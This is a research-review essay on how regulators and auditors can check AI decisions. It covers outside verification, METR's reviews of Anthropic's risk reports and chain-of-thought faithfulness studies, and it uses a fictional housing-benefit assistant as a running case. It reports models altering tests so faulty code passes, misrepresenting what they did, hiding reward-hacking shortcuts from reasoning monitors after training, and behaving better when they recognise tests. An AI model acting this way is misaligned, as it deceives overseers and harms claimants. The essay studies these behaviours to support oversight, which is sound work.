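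Some refused applicants can also rely on EU discrimination law. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU ruled that if an employer's pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that it isn't discriminating. The case was about pay, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a credit model. The applicant would still have to find statistics showing a similar disparity.

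### Independent verification

Courts and regulators see only a small share of AI systems, so some researchers want other outside bodies to check more of them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tools for this. A reviewer identifies who was responsible for each stage of the system and interviews them, along with users and people the system affects. The reviewer then scores the process and its results against a list of good practices and writes a report with recommendations.

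Interviews can reveal things that a test of the model would miss, such as that nobody asked loan officers what they needed. Kim and colleagues tried the tools on a large company's software for tagging business documents and a government agency's system for allocating housing help, and also interviewed six experts. They report that the process worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the researchers ran both trials themselves. They say larger and longer studies are needed.

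A reviewer also needs independence and access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposals for licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. The companies developing the most advanced models now largely decide who tests them, what the testers see, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings.

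California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve verification organisations but doesn't require any company to use one. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require an assessment every six months.

These measures mostly concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so they might not cover a lender's credit model at all. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover ordinary uses too, when the potential harm justifies it. They point out that the same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A finding should therefore apply only to a particular version and use, not to a brand or family of models. They also want the people who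 evaluate a model to be independent of whoever pays for the evaluation.

Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation and could benefit from a larger market for it. But their point about payment goes against the interests of any evaluator that would rather keep its clients happy. Accountants have had the same problem for decades.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two recent reviews show how the terms of access affect what outsiders can conclude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument much like an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support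 the one about severe misalignment, based partly on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the new ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included material missing from the public version, but they had no further access to check that material. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after feedback but none of its conclusions.

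The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that weren't public also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

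So METR agreed with Anthropic's top claim but rejected much of the support for it. A reader who learned only of the agreement would miss that disagreement, which matters for later models because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as capabilities grow.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the withheld examples, just as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. METR's judgment is more credible because METR criticised a company that could have blocked the review. But the public might never hear about a review that a company had blocked, so the lack of a published review is hard to interpret.

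METR had better terms in November, when it reviewed the report's section on AI that automates AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

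In a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be legitimate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important part of the argument. Outsiders do at least know that this evidence is missing. The White House's testing framework is unpublished, so they can't tell whether anything is missing from it.

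Outside review can also improve the original document. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. A regulator could ask any company that revises its explanation after a challenge to provide both versions and explain what changed.

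## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning serve as evidence?

Unlike the lender's credit model, a language model can write its own plain-English account of why it produced an output, and the company can offer that account to a regulator. The account is usually a chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers relied on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

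### Three records of one refusal

A caseworker at a fictional agency uses an AI assistant that can open the documents in a claimant's file and draft letters. The agency pays housing benefit to people with savings of up to $10,000. The assistant drafts a refusal for a man whose bank statement shows $11,200, and the caseworker wants to know how it decided to refuse him.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts a decision refusing a man's claim, and writes in its chain of thought that the claim fails because his savings are over the limit. When a user later asks why it refused him, the assistant replies that it reviewed the whole file and found that his savings were too high. This reply is new text and need not match what happened during the drafting.

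The agency's software also logged that the assistant opened the application form, the bank statement and a note in which an earlier caseworker called the man evasive. The assistant never opened a letter showing that $3,000 of his savings is compensation for an injury. The agency's rules don't count that compensation, so only $8,200 of his savings counts and he qualifies.

The log proves that the assistant didn't review the whole file. It is the strongest evidence of what the assistant did because ordinary software writes each entry as the action happens, so the caseworker doesn't have to trust the model's account. This assumes that the assistant can't edit the log or act outside it. But the log is the weakest evidence of why the assistant acted as it did. The entries would be the same whether the assistant skipped the letter because the file name was unclear, because the bank statement seemed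 to settle the matter, or because the note made the man look dishonest.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote before it answered, which may include a mistake or a plan | Whether something it didn't mention affected the answer |
| Explanation given afterwards | A possible cause that somebody can test | Whether that was the real cause |
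| Log of actions | What the assistant opened, changed or sent, and in what order | Why it did so |

An assistant's own summary of its work can't replace the log. The 2026 investigation *why do models task game* found that models misrepresent what they have done, often with no sign in the chain of thought of a plan to deceive. It couldn't determine how much of this reflected deceptive intent.

Explanations given afterwards can be just as unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other parts calculated. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method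 is correct, but the reply left out the lookup table.

### The hint experiment

Researchers seldom know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a clue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D.
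3. If the answer changes to D, count the clue as having influenced it.
4. Read the reasoning from the second attempt to see whether it mentions the clue.

The result is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the clue. Some answers change by chance, which can make the reasoning look worse than it is. Suppose a model changes 6% of its answers when asked the same questions again, and the changes are spread evenly over the other three options. Then 2% would switch to D without any clue. If 30% switch to D when the clue is there, about one in 15 of those switches is due to chance, and the reasoning behind them has no influence to report.

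In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with several kinds of clue. In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the models never mentioned the reordering in their explanations. The models instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

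Those models reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in about 25% of the cases where the clue affected its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of clue. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his clues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his definition of acknowledgment was broader. The definition can greatly affect the rate. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three methods of classifying the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning gave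 overall rates from 69.7% to 82.6% and ranked some models differently. A company that quotes one of these rates should therefore say which clues and which definition it used.

The kind of clue also affected how often models mentioned it. In Young's experiment, they did so in 79.4% of cases when the clue supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but in only 35.5% when it was supposedly the model's own earlier answer. This is worrying for the benefits agency, whose files contain many earlier decisions.

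People who read only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a clue and searched for words related to that clue. In 55.4% of these cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Words like "source" or "evaluation" will sometimes appear for unrelated reasons, particularly in long reasoning, so the 55.4% figure may be too high. But one model, GPT-OSS-120B, used none of the words in any of its 819 answers.

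The 2026 experiment closest to the caseworker's situation is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues). They gave 15 models clues about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. Each clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and appeared either in the user's message or in content that a tool had fetched. They counted the reasoning as recording the clue's influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

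All 15 models recorded the clue's influence less often when the clue came through a tool, and also when it was in raw material. Answers that followed the preference without recording the decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the clue came through a tool. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four. The note that called the man evasive also reached the assistant through a tool, as a raw document, so its absence from the reasoning shouldn't reassure the caseworker.

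A model's account of its reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that some models reached answers to hard mathematics problems through clearly illogical steps without acknowledging this. When the models were asked in a separate session to check their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its cases where a person had confirmed one, but it also raised false alarms on 40 of its other 56 problems. Asking a model to review its own reasoning may therefore leave evaluators with many false alarms to check and little usable evidence.

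### How training can spoil the evidence

Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a model that writes software might alter the tests so that its faulty code passes. If the model discusses the shortcut in its chain of thought, a monitor can catch it. Developers may be tempted to train the model not to write about such shortcuts.

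In a small Google training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

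If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number grew in line with those signs to 1,260, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was going away.

A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose it earns 10 points for a solution that passes and loses 4 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that honest work passes half the time and shortcuts always pass. Honest work then earns 5 points on average, while a shortcut earns 6 if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so it favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, even if the model has no intention of hiding them.

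In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from comparing only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

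Bayes' theorem shows how much the training weakened the evidence. Assume that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, and that an auditor starts at even odds on whether it took one. At the start of training, reasoning that mentions no shortcut multiplies the odds that the model took none by 1/0.112, or about 8.9, which raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 90%. By the end, the multiplier is 1/0.364, or about 2.7, and her confidence should rise only to 73%. The reasoning might look the same in both cases, so she has to ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised it.

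A model's stated reasoning may be uninformative even if developers don't train it directly. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting clues, the models mentioned the clues less than 2% of the time.

### When a model needs its written steps

The hint experiments mostly use clues that a model can follow without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers should think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. A scratchpad can omit many influences and still expose a complicated plan, because the model needs the scratchpad to carry out the plan. METR's experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for monitoring in practice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises other work with similar findings, but also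 cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined that answer.

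With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of mistake varied between tasks, so the researchers also compared the effect of the same kind on different tasks. Wrong numbers led to a wrong answer 16 times as often in difficult arithmetic as in school mathematics. The model's answer therefore depended much more on the written steps when the task was hard for it.

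This only partly supports METR's argument. Jia and Mu measured whether the text affects the answer, but a model can depend on its written steps and still respond to something it never mentions. They tested models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the one trained specifically to reason was much less likely to follow the mistakes. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a more capable model may not need to write out steps that an older one needed to.

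*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a reasonable objection to the hint experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider option D, and the reasoning might then accurately record the arguments that changed the answer. But an auditor looking for improper influence still needs to know what prompted the model to reconsider.

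Comparing one balance with a $10,000 limit is easy, so the benefits assistant probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning. If it had to work out a year's entitlement from irregular wages, the caseworker would probably learn more about the result from the written reasoning, and she could check the sums. She would need to check them because *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between the fidelity of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answers.

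### Measuring what happens inside the model

Some developers also examine the numbers a model calculates internally as it produces text, and report the findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers found patterns of internal activity related to fake or suspicious scenarios, some of which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that recognising tests had made some of its results look better.

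A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so suppressing the pattern is an important check. Researchers should also suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount, since any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

Researchers also need to check how they identified a pattern in the model's internal activity. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a behaviour from that activity. Jia and Mu's probe initially seemed to predict with 99.9% accuracy whether their model would ignore a planted mistake, correct it or follow it. But the labels partly reflected which kind of mistake they had planted, and with better labels the accuracy fell to 75.0%. Changing the activity that the probe relied on mostly failed to change the behaviour, and their most successful attempt changed it in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the mistake.

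Probes can still be useful for a narrow question. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a planted clue. The probes did as well as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Open-ended questions are harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of unexpected behaviour to an AI agent and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of three tools for reading the model's internal activity improved the agent's predictions. One tool describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find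 behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so success at that task may not carry over to ordinary use.

Karvonen and colleagues got their correct answers by editing the prompt and running the model again. Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but misread it in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The method uses the same idea as the fidelity tests for other models and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

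### What the benefits agency should keep and what it should send

The benefits agency can do this too. Suppose it repeats the man's case 30 times with the earlier caseworker's note and 30 times without it. The assistant opens the compensation letter in 6 of the runs with the note and 24 of the runs without it. The difference is far too large to be luck, so the agency should stop giving the assistant such notes. The result doesn't prove that the note caused the original mistake, because the assistant also missed the letter in 6 of the runs without the note.

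To repeat a case, the agency needs the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, and every document as it stood at the time. The log should also contain each tool call and its result, each draft, and every message the assistant sent, with times. The agency may not be able to keep the chain of thought. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* explains that developers receive an encrypted version of the model's reasoning and sometimes a summary. The agency should keep any summary, labeled as such, because investigators may find a lead in it.

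The agency should also log what the caseworker does. If she approves the draft after 15 seconds without opening the bank statement, the agency can't honestly present the refusal as her considered decision.

The agency shouldn't offer the claimant the chain of thought, a summary of it or the assistant's later explanation as the reason for the refusal. Any of them could omit the note, and he has no way to check whether they do. Whatever the law entitles him to, the agency should give him a rule and a set of facts that the caseworker has checked and is prepared to defend. Checking would have shown her that he qualifies.

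If she had also missed his compensation letter, the agency could still have told him in the refusal that it counted savings of $11,200 against a limit of $10,000. It could also have used the log to list the documents that she and the assistant opened. He would then have seen that neither had read the letter and that at least one had read a note calling him evasive.
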